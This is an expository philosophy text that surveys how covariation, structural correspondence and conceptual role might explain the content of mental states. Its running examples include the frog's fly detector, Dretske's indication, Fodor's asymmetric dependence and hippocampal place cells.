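# Explaining the aims and contents of mental states by structure, function or dynamics

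## What has to be explained, and how to tell whether an account succeeds

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Hopes, fears, memories and perceptions are also about things, but stones and rivers seem not to be. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* likens the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intentionality has little to do with doing things on purpose, since an intention to leave the room is only one intentional state among many.

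In 1874, Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality from medieval philosophy into modern debate. He held that all mental phenomena have it and that no physical phenomena do. If he was right, a complete physical description of the world would leave minds out. Tim Crane reports in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) that most analytic philosophers of the late twentieth century wanted to avoid that result without denying that people have beliefs. They usually looked for facts that involve no beliefs, wishes or meanings, and tried to show that these facts make a brain state a thought about spring rather than about flying pigs or nothing at all.

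### A belief, a desire and their fit with the world

Suppose one person believes that the hall light is on and another wants it to be on. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, use a pair like this to show that two states can share a content and still differ in kind. Content is what a mental state represents or is directed at, and in both cases it is that the hall light is on. The states differ in their roles, since the belief lets its owner act in ways that suit a lit hall, while the desire moves its owner to get the light on.

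Each state also has a success condition, which is how the world must be for the belief to be correct or the desire fulfilled. This pair shares the same condition. If the hall is dark, the believer has made a mistake and should change the belief, whereas the person with the desire has made no mistake, and it is the hall that should change. John Searle, in the encyclopedia entry *Intentionality*, calls this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction, while desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction.

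A frustrated desire therefore does not misrepresent anything. In an example from Morgan and Piccinini, Dizzy wants a martini that confers eternal life. No such drink exists, so her desire will not be satisfied, but she has made no mistake merely by wanting it. Thinking about something that does not exist is not in itself an error either. The belief that Elvis is dead is about a man who no longer exists, and it is true. So explaining how beliefs can be false does not explain how desires can be for things. Philosophers who derive content from biological function have mostly worked on belief-like states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Their results do not automatically apply to desires.

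### Three things called teleological

A salmon that meets a weir turns aside, tries another channel and carries on upstream. Its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it is aimed at an outcome that may never come about. A biologist who says that a heart is for pumping blood is describing what a part is there to do, and the claim would be true even of a heart that showed nothing like the salmon's persistence. A desire to see Lisbon is aimed at seeing Lisbon even in someone who never buys a ticket. Philosophers call all three teleological, from the Greek for "end", and they are easy to confuse.

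Function, aboutness and goal-directed behaviour do not always occur together. Hearts and stomachs have functions that they can fail to perform, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, neither is about anything. An idle wish for Lisbon has an object but leads to no behaviour. Even after an observer has described every turn a salmon makes, it remains an open question whether the salmon represents its spawning ground or wants to reach it.

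Pursuit, function and desire each involve an outcome that may not occur. The salmon may die below the weir, the heart may stop, and the traveller may stay at home. This resemblance is a large part of why people hope to explain the aims of minds through goal-directed behaviour or biological function, both of which look easier to describe without mentioning minds. It is also where a theorist can most easily take for granted what needs explaining. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1952) allowed only two readings of the statement that an acorn's purpose is to grow into an oak. It is either about some agent's purpose or about the acorn's dispositions and tendencies. The first reading presupposes a mind, and the second leaves unclear what would count as failure. Biologically minded philosophers have since tried to supply a third reading, on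 which a thing's purpose depends on its history of selection.

### Chisholm's argument that aboutness is not a physical relation

Physical relations hold only between things that exist. If the sun shines on a garden, both the sun and the garden must exist. But a child can love Santa Claus and hope to meet a unicorn, although neither exists. The relation between a thought and what it is about therefore cannot be physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits this argument to Chisholm, though others often attribute it to Brentano. Brentano did see the difficulty. In 1911 he wrote that only the thinker has to exist, and that thinking of something might better be called "quasi-relational".

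Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), makes the point with Diogenes, who cannot sit in his tub unless there is a tub but can look for an honest man even if there are none. He then moves from the states to the sentences that report them, and gives three marks of an intentional sentence:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it names exists, or that it does not. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves it open whether there are honest men.
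- Neither the sentence nor its denial settles whether the clause inside it is true. "James believes there are tigers in India" is compatible with there being none.
- Swapping one description for another of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was in command; they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

A sentence needs only one of these marks to qualify. Chisholm argues that describing physical things never requires such sentences, whereas describing psychological attitudes does, unless the speaker invents special terms that have no use outside psychology. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" translates without loss into a sentence about which keys produce which slip, so it is not a counterexample. He could find no similar translation for "James believes there are tigers in India".

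The linguistic version has not held up well. Chisholm (1967), in an entry also titled *Intentionality*, himself pointed out that "New Zealand is devoid of unicorns" describes a physical matter without implying that there are unicorns, and that statements about necessity also resist substitution. Searle adds that some reports of intentional states allow substitution. If Sam saw the Eiffel Tower, then he saw the tallest iron structure in Paris, whatever he knows about the tower. Searle thinks the marks belong to the reports, not the states.

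None of this affects the argument about Santa and the garden, which does not depend on sentences. But Searle's distinction between a state's content and its object does weaken it. The belief that Santa comes on Christmas Eve has a content but no object, because nothing in the world fits the content. On this view, having a content is not a relation to the thing thought about. The argument then rules out any theory that equates a state's content with a physical connection to its object, but content could still depend on other physical facts. For example, a thinker might build the concept of a unicorn from concepts of horses and horns, which have ordinary connections to horses and horns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that this strategy has well-known problems, and that even some of the simplest representations might turn out to be empty. Searle himself does not try to reduce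 content to other physical facts, because he thinks intentionality is irreducible, though it is a biological phenomenon like digestion.

### The state, its target and its content

Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a slinking cat. Philosophers conventionally write the brain state that does the representing in capitals, as CAT. The paper is what the person is representing on this occasion, which Robert Cummins named the target. The state's content, cat, determines that CAT applies only to cats. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content does not fit its target, as it does here because the paper is not a cat.

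A theorist can ask what makes the brain state a representation at all, what makes the paper its target at that moment, and what gives it the content *cat*. These questions may have different answers. The paper is plausibly the target partly because light from it set off the state. If that also settled the content, there would be no mistake to explain. Most of the theories in the chapters ahead try to answer the question about content, and some of them assume that the state is a representation.

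### The frog and the four kinds of fact

Human beliefs are hard to start with because each one is connected to thousands of others, so philosophers have often started with the frog. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, a certain state occurs in its visual system and the frog snaps, often catching a fly. It also snaps at a small dark pellet if an experimenter flicks one past. Philosophers still dispute what the state represents, and the answer determines whether a frog that swallows the pellet has made a mistake.

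An account can draw on covariation, structure, dynamics and function. Covariation is a reliable statistical or causal dependence between an inner state and a condition in the world, such as the dependence of the frog's state on small, dark, moving things. Structure is relevant when relations among inner states mirror relations among things outside, as when neighbouring places in the frog's brain respond to neighbouring directions in the scene. Dynamics is the way a system changes over time, especially whether it still heads towards the same outcome after a disturbance. Function is what a part contributes to the system that contains it or, on a different understanding, the effect for which past parts of that type were selected.

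### Six tests

**Error.** The account must leave room for mistakes and, in the case of desires, for frustration. A crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. If the paper caused CAT, then CAT applies to the paper and the person was right. Chisholm found the same fault in Rudolf Carnap's definition, on which a speaker's word applies to whatever meets the condition for the speaker's being willing to use it. Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and answers yes to "Hund?". By Carnap's definition, the fox meets the condition for "Hund". Going by the majority of cases does not help, because if this is the only fox Karl has ever met, it falls outside his word "Fuchs".

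**Determinacy.** The account must pick out one content from its rivals. CAT should mean cat, not cat-or-crumpled-paper. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not the light it reflects or the firing of cells in the retina, although all of these lie on the same causal chain. A theory that cannot exclude crumpled paper from the content of CAT also cannot explain why applying CAT to crumpled paper is a mistake. But a theory can allow for error without settling the content, for example if it implies that the frog sometimes goes wrong but leaves several incompatible descriptions of what it gets wrong.

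**Absence.** People think about things that are not there. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, talk of a friend's childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. The dog story causes a thought about a cat, though Scott makes no mistake. Thoughts about things that never existed, like unicorns, are even harder to explain. A frog may have no thoughts about absent flies, so a theory that fails this test could still cover frogs. It would be incomplete because it could not extend to Scott, whereas a theory that makes all error impossible is false.

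**Independence from minds.** The account must not use what it is supposed to explain. The obvious repair to Carnap's definition, counting only objects that Karl *believes* to meet the condition, breaks this requirement because belief is one of the states to be explained. Chisholm shows how hard it is to avoid such terms. Jones hears some words as a sign that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. Suppose that this means only that he would be surprised to find her missing. He will not be surprised if he never goes to the station, so the definition must add that he goes there, looks for her, does not take someone else for her, and does not believe he is at the bus terminal. "Look for", "take" and "believe" are all intentional. Chisholm did allow that one might describe a dog's response to a dinner bell without such words, which gives some support to starting with simple animals.

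The same test applies to appeals to purpose. The sentences in a book mean something because writers and readers interpret them, and a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor because someone designed it to. Intentionality that depends on other minds in this way is derived. Original intentionality does not depend on the intentions of a designer, user or interpreter, and an account must explain it to avoid circularity. Daniel Dennett denies that the two can be sharply distinguished.

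**Correctness.** Beliefs are true or false and perceptions accurate or illusory, so an account must supply a standard that a state can meet or miss. David Hume warned against deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is, and a standard of correctness can look like an "ought". The usual reply distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive norms. A prescriptive norm, such as the rule against breaking promises, implies that someone ought to do something. A descriptive norm sorts cases into proper and defective without implying that anyone ought to do anything. For example, a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin is defective because secreting it is still the gland's function, but nobody has broken a rule. Philosophers who ground content in function hold that truth and falsity rest on descriptive norms. Tyler Burge objects that biological success and correctness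 are different things. An account fails more plainly if it only describes what a state usually does, since what is unusual need not be incorrect.

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find that one prominent attack on function-based theories relies on a shorter list of requirements: content must be capable of being true or false, and it must be intensional, the feature that Chisholm's Eisenhower example illustrates. Truth and falsity fall under correctness. Intensionality makes determinacy more demanding, because a full account of human belief must distinguish between contents even when they are about the same man.

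**Explanation.** Morgan and Piccinini illustrate the oddest part of the puzzle with Suzy, who went to Graceland because she wanted to meet Elvis. Her desire seems to have moved her because of what it was directed at, yet Elvis was not there to act on her. An account must show how a state's having this content rather than another makes a difference to what its owner does. Theories that place content in distant causes or in evolutionary history are most at risk of failing here, because whatever moves Suzy's legs is in her body now. If we could explain why she went to Graceland and not to Nashville without mentioning content, the account would have given her desire a content that makes no difference to what she does.

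## Building content from covariation

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Problems like this led the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in a 1977 paper, to explain a representation's content by what causes it rather than by what it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* begins its history of modern causal theories with that paper.

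Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, states a crude causal theory on which a state represents flies if and only if flies and that state are causally correlated. On this theory, the frog's state is about a fly because a fly caused it and flies have caused other states like it. The theory defines representation without mentioning minds. It also improves on the idea that each state represents whatever caused it on that occasion, because a correlation holds between kinds of event, so one stray pellet need not change what the state represents.

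### Dretske's notion of indication

Fred Dretske gave the idea a precise form in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). One thing indicates another, or carries information about it, when the first guarantees the second. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, writes the definition in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

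Pr(s is F, given r and k) = 1, but Pr(s is F, given k alone) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge indicates that there is petrol left if, given its reading, the probability of there being petrol is 1. The mention of knowledge looks circular, but Dretske replies that the definition can be applied again to whatever the receiver knows. For a frog's nerve cell, k can simply be dropped.

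Indication requires more than coincidence. If two rooms are at 72°F, a thermometer in one indicates only that room's temperature, because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F.

Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red and the information that it is round, each at 0.91, without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link met the standard. And any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know from that alone that the ball is red.

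The obvious objection is that nothing in nature is so reliable. *Probability and information (1983)*, a commentary on Dretske, argues that some measurement errors cannot be eliminated. Dretske answers that we always work out probabilities against a background we treat as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but an engineer ignores this possibility when working out what the needle indicates. Dretske calls this background the channel conditions and sets the probability of any change in them at zero.

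In his doorbell example, indication passes along a chain. The sound reaching someone's ears indicates that the bell is ringing, and the ringing indicates that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound indicates that too. One signal therefore carries many pieces of information. Whatever indicates that a figure is a square also indicates that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square.

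Indication already has a little of the intensionality of thought. If all the spheres in a room happen to be plastic, a brain state may indicate that a thing is spherical without indicating that it is plastic. But when a law connects two properties, such as being water and containing oxygen atoms, no signal can indicate the first without the second. A child, however, can believe that there is water in a glass without believing anything about oxygen. Dretske also accepts that indication cannot be mistaken. He says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So a theory of belief has to add something to indication to make error possible.

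### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a detector cell in a frog's visual system has fired 1,000 times. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Flies caused 900 of the firings and pellets caused 90. The other 10 were spontaneous, with nothing outside the frog to set them off. We would like to say that the state represents a fly and that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The crude theory leads somewhere else:

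1. The state has several causes, so the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. The natural rule is to choose the condition that a firing predicts best.
2. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 900 in 1,000, or 0.90.
3. Given a firing, the probability of a fly or a pellet is 990 in 1,000, or 0.99.
4. By the rule, then, the state represents a fly or a pellet.
5. A pellet is a fly or a pellet, so the frog that snaps at one has made no mistake.

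Better data would not help, because every fly is also "a fly or a pellet". The disjunction is therefore never less probable than the fly alone, and a single firing caused by a pellet makes it more probable. The ten spontaneous firings count as errors only until someone adds their internal causes to the disjunction. This difficulty of keeping the causes of mistakes out of a state's content is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor named in 1984.

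Dretske's stricter definition gives the same result. If the channel conditions rule out spontaneous firings, each of the remaining 990 firings guarantees a fly or a pellet, but the probability of a fly is only 900 in 990, or about 0.91. The firing then indicates "fly or pellet" but not "fly". A theorist could raise the probability of a fly to 1 by ruling out pellets as well, but would need a reason to rule them out.

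Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, regard the "or" in "flies or pellets" as a distraction. A frog's having a thought about flies or pellets may seem absurd, but "dark object" causes the same problem. It also covers the pellets, and it seems like a reasonable thing for a frog to represent.

The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake, as when talk of a dog reminded Scott of his cat. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes a person think of a dog. A causal theorist has to explain why this thought is about dogs rather than about the broader category "dogs or questions".

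### The retina as a better candidate than the fly

One might reverse the probability and ask how likely the cell is to fire given a fly. Suppose 1,000 flies and 900 pellets have crossed the frog's view, one at a time. On 990 of those occasions, the object was close enough to cast a certain pattern on the retina, and the cell fired every time the pattern occurred.

| Candidate content | Times it occurred | Firings on those occasions | Probability of the candidate, given a firing | Probability of a firing, given the candidate |
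|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fly or pellet | 1,900 | 990 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Pattern on the retina | 990 | 990 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the last column, "fly" does better than "fly or pellet" because most pellets went by without setting off the cell, but the retinal pattern does better than both. This is the distality problem, the difficulty of showing that a state represents a distant object rather than the light or nerve signals in between. The case has the same structure as the doorbell chain, with the fly in place of the button and the retinal pattern in place of the bell.

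The cell would be more tightly linked to the pattern than to flies even if the invented figures were different, because a fly can affect the cell only through the retina and sometimes fails to produce the pattern. Requiring the cell's firing to guarantee a fly does not help either, since such a firing would also guarantee the pattern.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, tested this systematically. They took eight rules for choosing a content from probabilities alone, including both rules above, and 240 combinations of them. Some rules can avoid disjunctions and some can avoid the retina, but none can do both. Choosing the condition that is most probable given a firing sometimes favours the fly over the retina, for example when flies cast many different patterns and no single pattern is common, but that rule always fails to avoid disjunctions. They found one measure that passes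 both tests, based on the difference between squared probabilities, but it fails in the ordinary case in which flies and pellets each make a firing more likely. They conclude that no plausible version of the approach has yet worked, not that the approach is hopeless.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) instead limits the candidates for what a mental term refers to. A mental term for a natural kind refers to whichever natural kind causes it most efficiently, meaning the kind that triggers it in the largest share of encounters. Neither "dog or distant fox" nor a retinal pattern seems to be a natural kind, so neither is a candidate. Only this limit rules out the retinal pattern, because dogs can never be more efficient causes than the patterns through which they act. But the limit doesn't exclude every wrong candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child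 who has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has rarely recognised a real pig. If questions are a linguistic kind, then on this theory the child's PIG refers to the question. The theory also covers only natural kinds, so it doesn't explain thoughts about chairs.

### Privileged conditions

Stampe proposed that a mental state's content is whatever causes it under normal conditions. Similarly, twelve rings in a stump show that the tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, but a tree may not add a ring in a very bad year. For mental states, causes that operate only in fog or under the influence of a drug do not count. On this view, someone who takes a fox for a dog at dusk has made a mistake, because foxes do not trigger the concept DOG in good light.

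Restricting the account to good conditions handles dim light and drugs fairly well. But even at noon, a dog causes the state by way of a retinal pattern, so the state covaries with the pattern too. And being asked what kind of animal Fido is can cause the state in normal conditions with no dog present. Fodor also objected that if only dogs cause the state in good light, the theorist must explain why its content is *dog* and not *dog in good light*. He added that even if the state does mean *dog* in good light, the theorist needs a reason to think it keeps that meaning in fog, where both dogs and foxes cause it.

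The frog example shows how easily the answer can become circular. The frog snaps at pellets even in perfect light and at close range, so flies are the sole cause of the state only when nobody is flicking pellets. If a theorist counts those conditions as normal because pellets fool the frog, the theorist is using the state's content to decide which conditions are normal, when the conditions were supposed to determine the content. If "normal" just means "usual", an experimenter could change what the state represents by flicking enough pellets. If it means that the frog's visual system is working as it should, the theorist must explain "should" without appealing to the frog getting things right.

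The same question arises for Dretske's channel conditions. He admits that deciding what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and replies that the same is true of our ordinary concept of knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of knowledge, but it helps less in explaining original intentionality, because the purposes that make one choice more practical than another belong to people who already have minds.

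Dretske allowed for false belief by giving special status to the period when someone is learning a concept. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded to the wrong thing, and the child has a false belief.

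Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning a word from having learned it. He also asked why we shouldn't say that the child learned *bird or aeroplane*, since an aeroplane would have set off the structure too if one had appeared during the lessons. If the answer is that the teacher meant *bird*, the child's content depends on the teacher's intention, and the account relies on a mind to explain content.

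One of Dretske's arguments makes this harder to reject. To show that a child taught the word "water" has not learned *thing containing oxygen atoms*, he suggests testing the child on rust and air, which contain oxygen but which the child will not call water. But if responses to new samples can rule out a content, it seems the response to the aeroplane should count in favour of *bird or aeroplane*.

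### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, does without special conditions or periods. Pellets set off the frog's state only because flies do, he could say, whereas flies would set it off even if pellets did not. A state means *fly* if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that flies cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, it does so only because flies do, and the reverse is not true.
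- The dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The last condition deals with Pavlov's dogs. They came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but salivation is not a thought about food. The condition is met only if breaking the link between food and salivation now would immediately break the link between the bell and salivation.

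The theory handles thoughts about absent things well. A question about Fido makes people think of dogs only because dogs themselves make people think of dogs, so the question is not part of what the thought is about. There could even be a law connecting the property of being a unicorn with the concept UNICORN, although there are no unicorns. The same explanation fails for Vulcan, a planet that never existed, because laws connect properties, not individuals.

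The retina also poses a problem for Fodor's conditions, because flies affect the cell through retinal patterns. Suppose flies always produce the same pattern. If that pattern stopped setting off the cell, flies would stop setting it off too. But if flies came to look different, the old pattern would still set off the cell and flies would not. The link between flies and the cell therefore depends on the link between the pattern and the cell, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state represents the pattern. If flies instead produce many patterns, no single link supports all the others, and the state has no content. An electrode in the frog's brain is another difficulty, since it could make the cell fire even if flies never did.

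The theory also has trouble with things that the perceiver cannot tell apart. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could distinguish. Anything that stopped one from triggering the thought of jade would have stopped the other too, so neither link was more basic. Frogs may be in the same position with flies and pellets. If the cell responds to both simply as small, dark, moving things, neither link can be broken without breaking the other.

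Several critics have asked why there should be any such dependence. The firing of a cell is a physical event, and many things should be able to cause it independently of one another. Saying that foxes set off DOG only because people take them for dogs would be circular, because that explanation relies on what DOG means. A defender could reply that the theory needs the dependence only to exist, whatever explains it. That would avoid the circle, but someone would then have to show that the frog's response to pellets depends on its response to flies, without first assuming that the pellets are mistakes.

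### Guidance without a standard

Covariation does help to explain how a state can guide behaviour. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, and it also makes the person inside believe it. The same knocks may frighten a fly off the door, but any equally loud knocks would have done that. Dretske concludes that information causes a belief when the property of the signal that carries the information also produces the belief. Similarly, snapping whenever the cell fires is a good way for the frog to get food because 900 of the 1,000 firings come from flies.

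But the strongest covariation is not always the most useful. Roche and Sober compare two frogs. One has a single state that occurs whenever there is a fly or a pellet, and it always snaps. The other has one state for flies and another for pellets. It sometimes mistakes one for the other, and it snaps only when it is in its fly state. The second frog misses some flies, but it does better than the first if the harm from the pellets it avoids outweighs the food it loses. So widening a state's content until no errors remain changes more than the description, because a frog whose states really worked that way would swallow every pellet.

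The comparison depends on benefits and costs as well as probabilities, and the count of firings doesn't include benefits or costs. The count does show which causes are usual, so it supplies a norm in the weak, statistical sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but an unusual cause isn't necessarily a mistaken one. Dretske later turned to functions for the missing standard. Some philosophers deny that covariation is ever content.

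## Building content from structure and causal role

A street map helps a traveller because the arrangement of points on it matches the arrangement of places in the city. Unlike a frog's detector cell, which is useful because it reacts to whatever passes in front of the frog, the map does not react to anything, and it works just as well at home before the trip. Many philosophers think that some brain states represent things the way a map does. Others start from a state's role in a person's thinking, especially the inferences it takes part in. On both views, a state's content depends on its relations to other inner states, and not only on what causes it.

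### Maps on paper and in the hippocampus

Structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among inner states mirror relations among things in the world. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, states the idea formally. Call the inner states vehicles, and let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. V corresponds to H if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and meets this condition for every pair of vehicles:

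V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map of Europe, the vehicles are dots and f takes each dot to a city. V might be the relation of being less than 5 cm apart and H the relation of being less than 500 km apart. Both relations are spatial in this example, but in other cases V and H can be different kinds of relation.

The standard example from the brain is the rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so their pattern of excitation mirrors the layout of the places, although their physical arrangement in the brain does not. When the rat is resting, the cells also fire in sequences that match routes. Williams (2025) reports in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language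 Models?* that, according to several models of route planning, the brain uses this network to find the shortest way to a goal.

Without these connections, the place cells would just be a set of detectors. Morgan and Piccinini describe a model by Samsonovich and McNaughton in which signals about the rat's speed and direction move a "bump" of activity across the network so that it tracks the rat's position. Samsonovich and McNaughton think it is misleading to call a single place cell a representation.

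The case of the resting rat also favors this approach over the crude causal theory, because a sequence of firings can be about a corridor that the rat is not in and that is not affecting its senses.

### How a map can be wrong

Suppose two place cells for opposite ends of an arena come to excite each other strongly by accident. Strong mutual excitation stands for nearness, but the places are far apart, so the map is wrong. A rat that relies on it may choose a needlessly long route.

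This verdict assumes we already know which place each cell stands for. If a structure represented whatever it corresponds to, it could never misrepresent anything. A street map of Lisbon with one street out of place would be a perfect map of a slightly different city rather than a faulty map of Lisbon.

Something besides correspondence must therefore link the map to its target. On a printed map, names do this by convention, and conventions depend on minds. For place cells, the obvious candidate is covariation, so that each cell stands for the place where it usually fires. Covariation would then determine which places the map is about, and the connections between cells would represent how those places are related.

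### Why correspondence is cheap

Suppose a nerve cell can fire at three rates. The table shows three ways of matching the rates with things in the world.

| Firings per second | Distance | Weight | Distance, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | near | light | middle |
| 10 | middle | medium | far |
| 20 | far | heavy | near |

"Faster than" among the rates mirrors "farther than" among the distances, but it mirrors "heavier than" among the weights equally well. Even in the shuffled column, there is a relation that mirrors "farther than" exactly. It holds only from 10 to 5, from 10 to 20, and from 5 to 20. We have no word for this relation, but in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation.

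The mathematician Max Newman made the general point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman explains sameness of structure using the example of a group of people. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

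Now suppose that the group has four members in a ring, each of whom knows only the two neighbours. A spoon, a shoe, a cloud and the Moon can have this structure too:

1. Pair each object with one of the four people.
2. Define a relation that holds between two objects just when the people paired with them know each other.
3. That relation exists, because listing its pairs is enough to define it.
4. Under that relation, the four objects have the same structure as the group.

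The same procedure works for any structure and any collection of the right size. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* argues that this is damaging because everything else would follow from logic, whereas knowledge of the external world ought to come from experience. Newman considered the reply that only real relations count, not ones made up by listing pairs. He thought its defenders would eventually have to separate important relations from trivial ones. Russell conceded the objection in a letter.

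Newman's argument about knowledge also applies to content. If correspondence were enough for representation, any four brain states would represent any four things. Excluding made-up relations would not help, because "farther than" and "heavier than" are both real.

The same problem arises when someone clearly makes a mistake. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses, so information alone cannot show that they misrepresent it. Structure cannot show this either, because a mirror image preserves every distance between objects. To find the mistake, we have to look at how the person uses the visual states.

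### Requiring that the system exploit the correspondence

The usual repair is to count only correspondences that the system exploits. The most detailed version comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Williams, who applies it to language models, divides it into two requirements. One is causal sensitivity, which requires that the relation between the vehicles affect later processing. For example, slight differences in colour between nerve cells might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but they would fail this requirement because nothing in the brain compares the cells' colours.

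The other requirement is success relevance, meaning that the system's success must depend on how well its inner relation matches the outer one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might even be sensitive to the distances between the patterns, but the match with the asteroids does not help the frog catch prey.

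These requirements rule out many of the unwanted correspondences. Suppose a circuit compares the firing rates for two objects and sends the animal towards the one with the lower rate. If the lower rate corresponds to the nearer object, the animal saves effort. The correspondence with distance, rather than with weight, explains this success. The requirements also rule out the shuffled relation, because the circuit isn't sensitive to it.

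Shea also uses the idea of exploitation to separate structure from covariation. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. An observer could order the calls by how high above the ground each predator is usually found. But a monkey reacts to the eagle call without comparing it with the others. The monkeys therefore exploit the covariation between each call and its predator, not the correspondence between the order of the calls and the predators' heights.

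Artiga argues that "exploit" is still ambiguous. On a weak reading, a system exploits a correspondence if the correspondence explains how the system uses each vehicle. Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between firing rates then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times higher" between frequencies, and the cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right times. On this reading, nearly every detector is a structural representation, so the comparison with maps no longer distinguishes a special kind of representation.

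A stronger reading also requires the system to use the relations between vehicles, the way a traveller from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map. The cricket doesn't use the relation between on and off, so its cell no longer qualifies. Artiga suspects that the extra conditions in stronger definitions like this may explain what defenders say structure explains.

### Whether exploitation already involves function

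We can describe causal sensitivity without mentioning any purpose, but we can't describe success that way. One rat reaches the food by a short route and another wanders into a corner. A physical description covers both journeys without marking either as a failure. If a theorist says that the second rat failed because it wanted food, the theory relies on a desire, which is one of the states it was supposed to explain. If the standard of success comes from a scientist's interest in how rats find food, the map's content depends on the scientist.

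For Shea, a task is something a system has the function of doing. As Williams explains the account, an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour, whether through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping the individual to survive. So the exploitation requirement brings in function, as Shea intends. Structural correspondence is then one part of a functional theory, and it leaves room for error only if the theory's notion of function allows for malfunction.

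Structure can still give a cell content when covariation alone cannot. Suppose a new cell joined the rat's network and formed connections with other place cells before it had ever responded to a place. Those connections could make it stand for a location, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a town by its position among the other dots. But exploitation doesn't always determine a single content. In an open arena, the excitation between cells corresponds to travel time as well as distance, and the rat's success seems to depend on both.

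### Content as a role in reasoning

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causes and by their effects on behaviour and on other mental states. Functionalists use these roles to distinguish a belief about the hall light from a desire about it. Conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block defended in 1986, extends this idea to content. Morgan and Piccinini trace it to Wilfrid Sellars, who compared thoughts to sentences and held that a thought's content comes from a role like the one a sentence plays in a language. For example, a mental symbol means *and* if a thinker is ready to infer P and to infer Q from "P and Q", and to infer "P and Q" from P and Q together.

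The theory does well on two of the tests. Someone who doesn't know that Eisenhower succeeded Truman will draw different conclusions from thoughts about Eisenhower and thoughts about Truman's successor, so the theory can give these thoughts different contents even though they are about the same man. It also ties content closely to behaviour, because the role of Suzy's desire to meet Elvis includes its tendency to make her go to Graceland.

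Its main weakness, according to Morgan and Piccinini, is that many contents seem to depend on how a state relates to the world. Someone who knows that A is nearer than B and B is nearer than C will infer that A is nearer than C, and the inference has the same pattern if "lighter" replaces "nearer". A role that consists only of relations among thoughts is itself a structure, so it faces Newman's objection.

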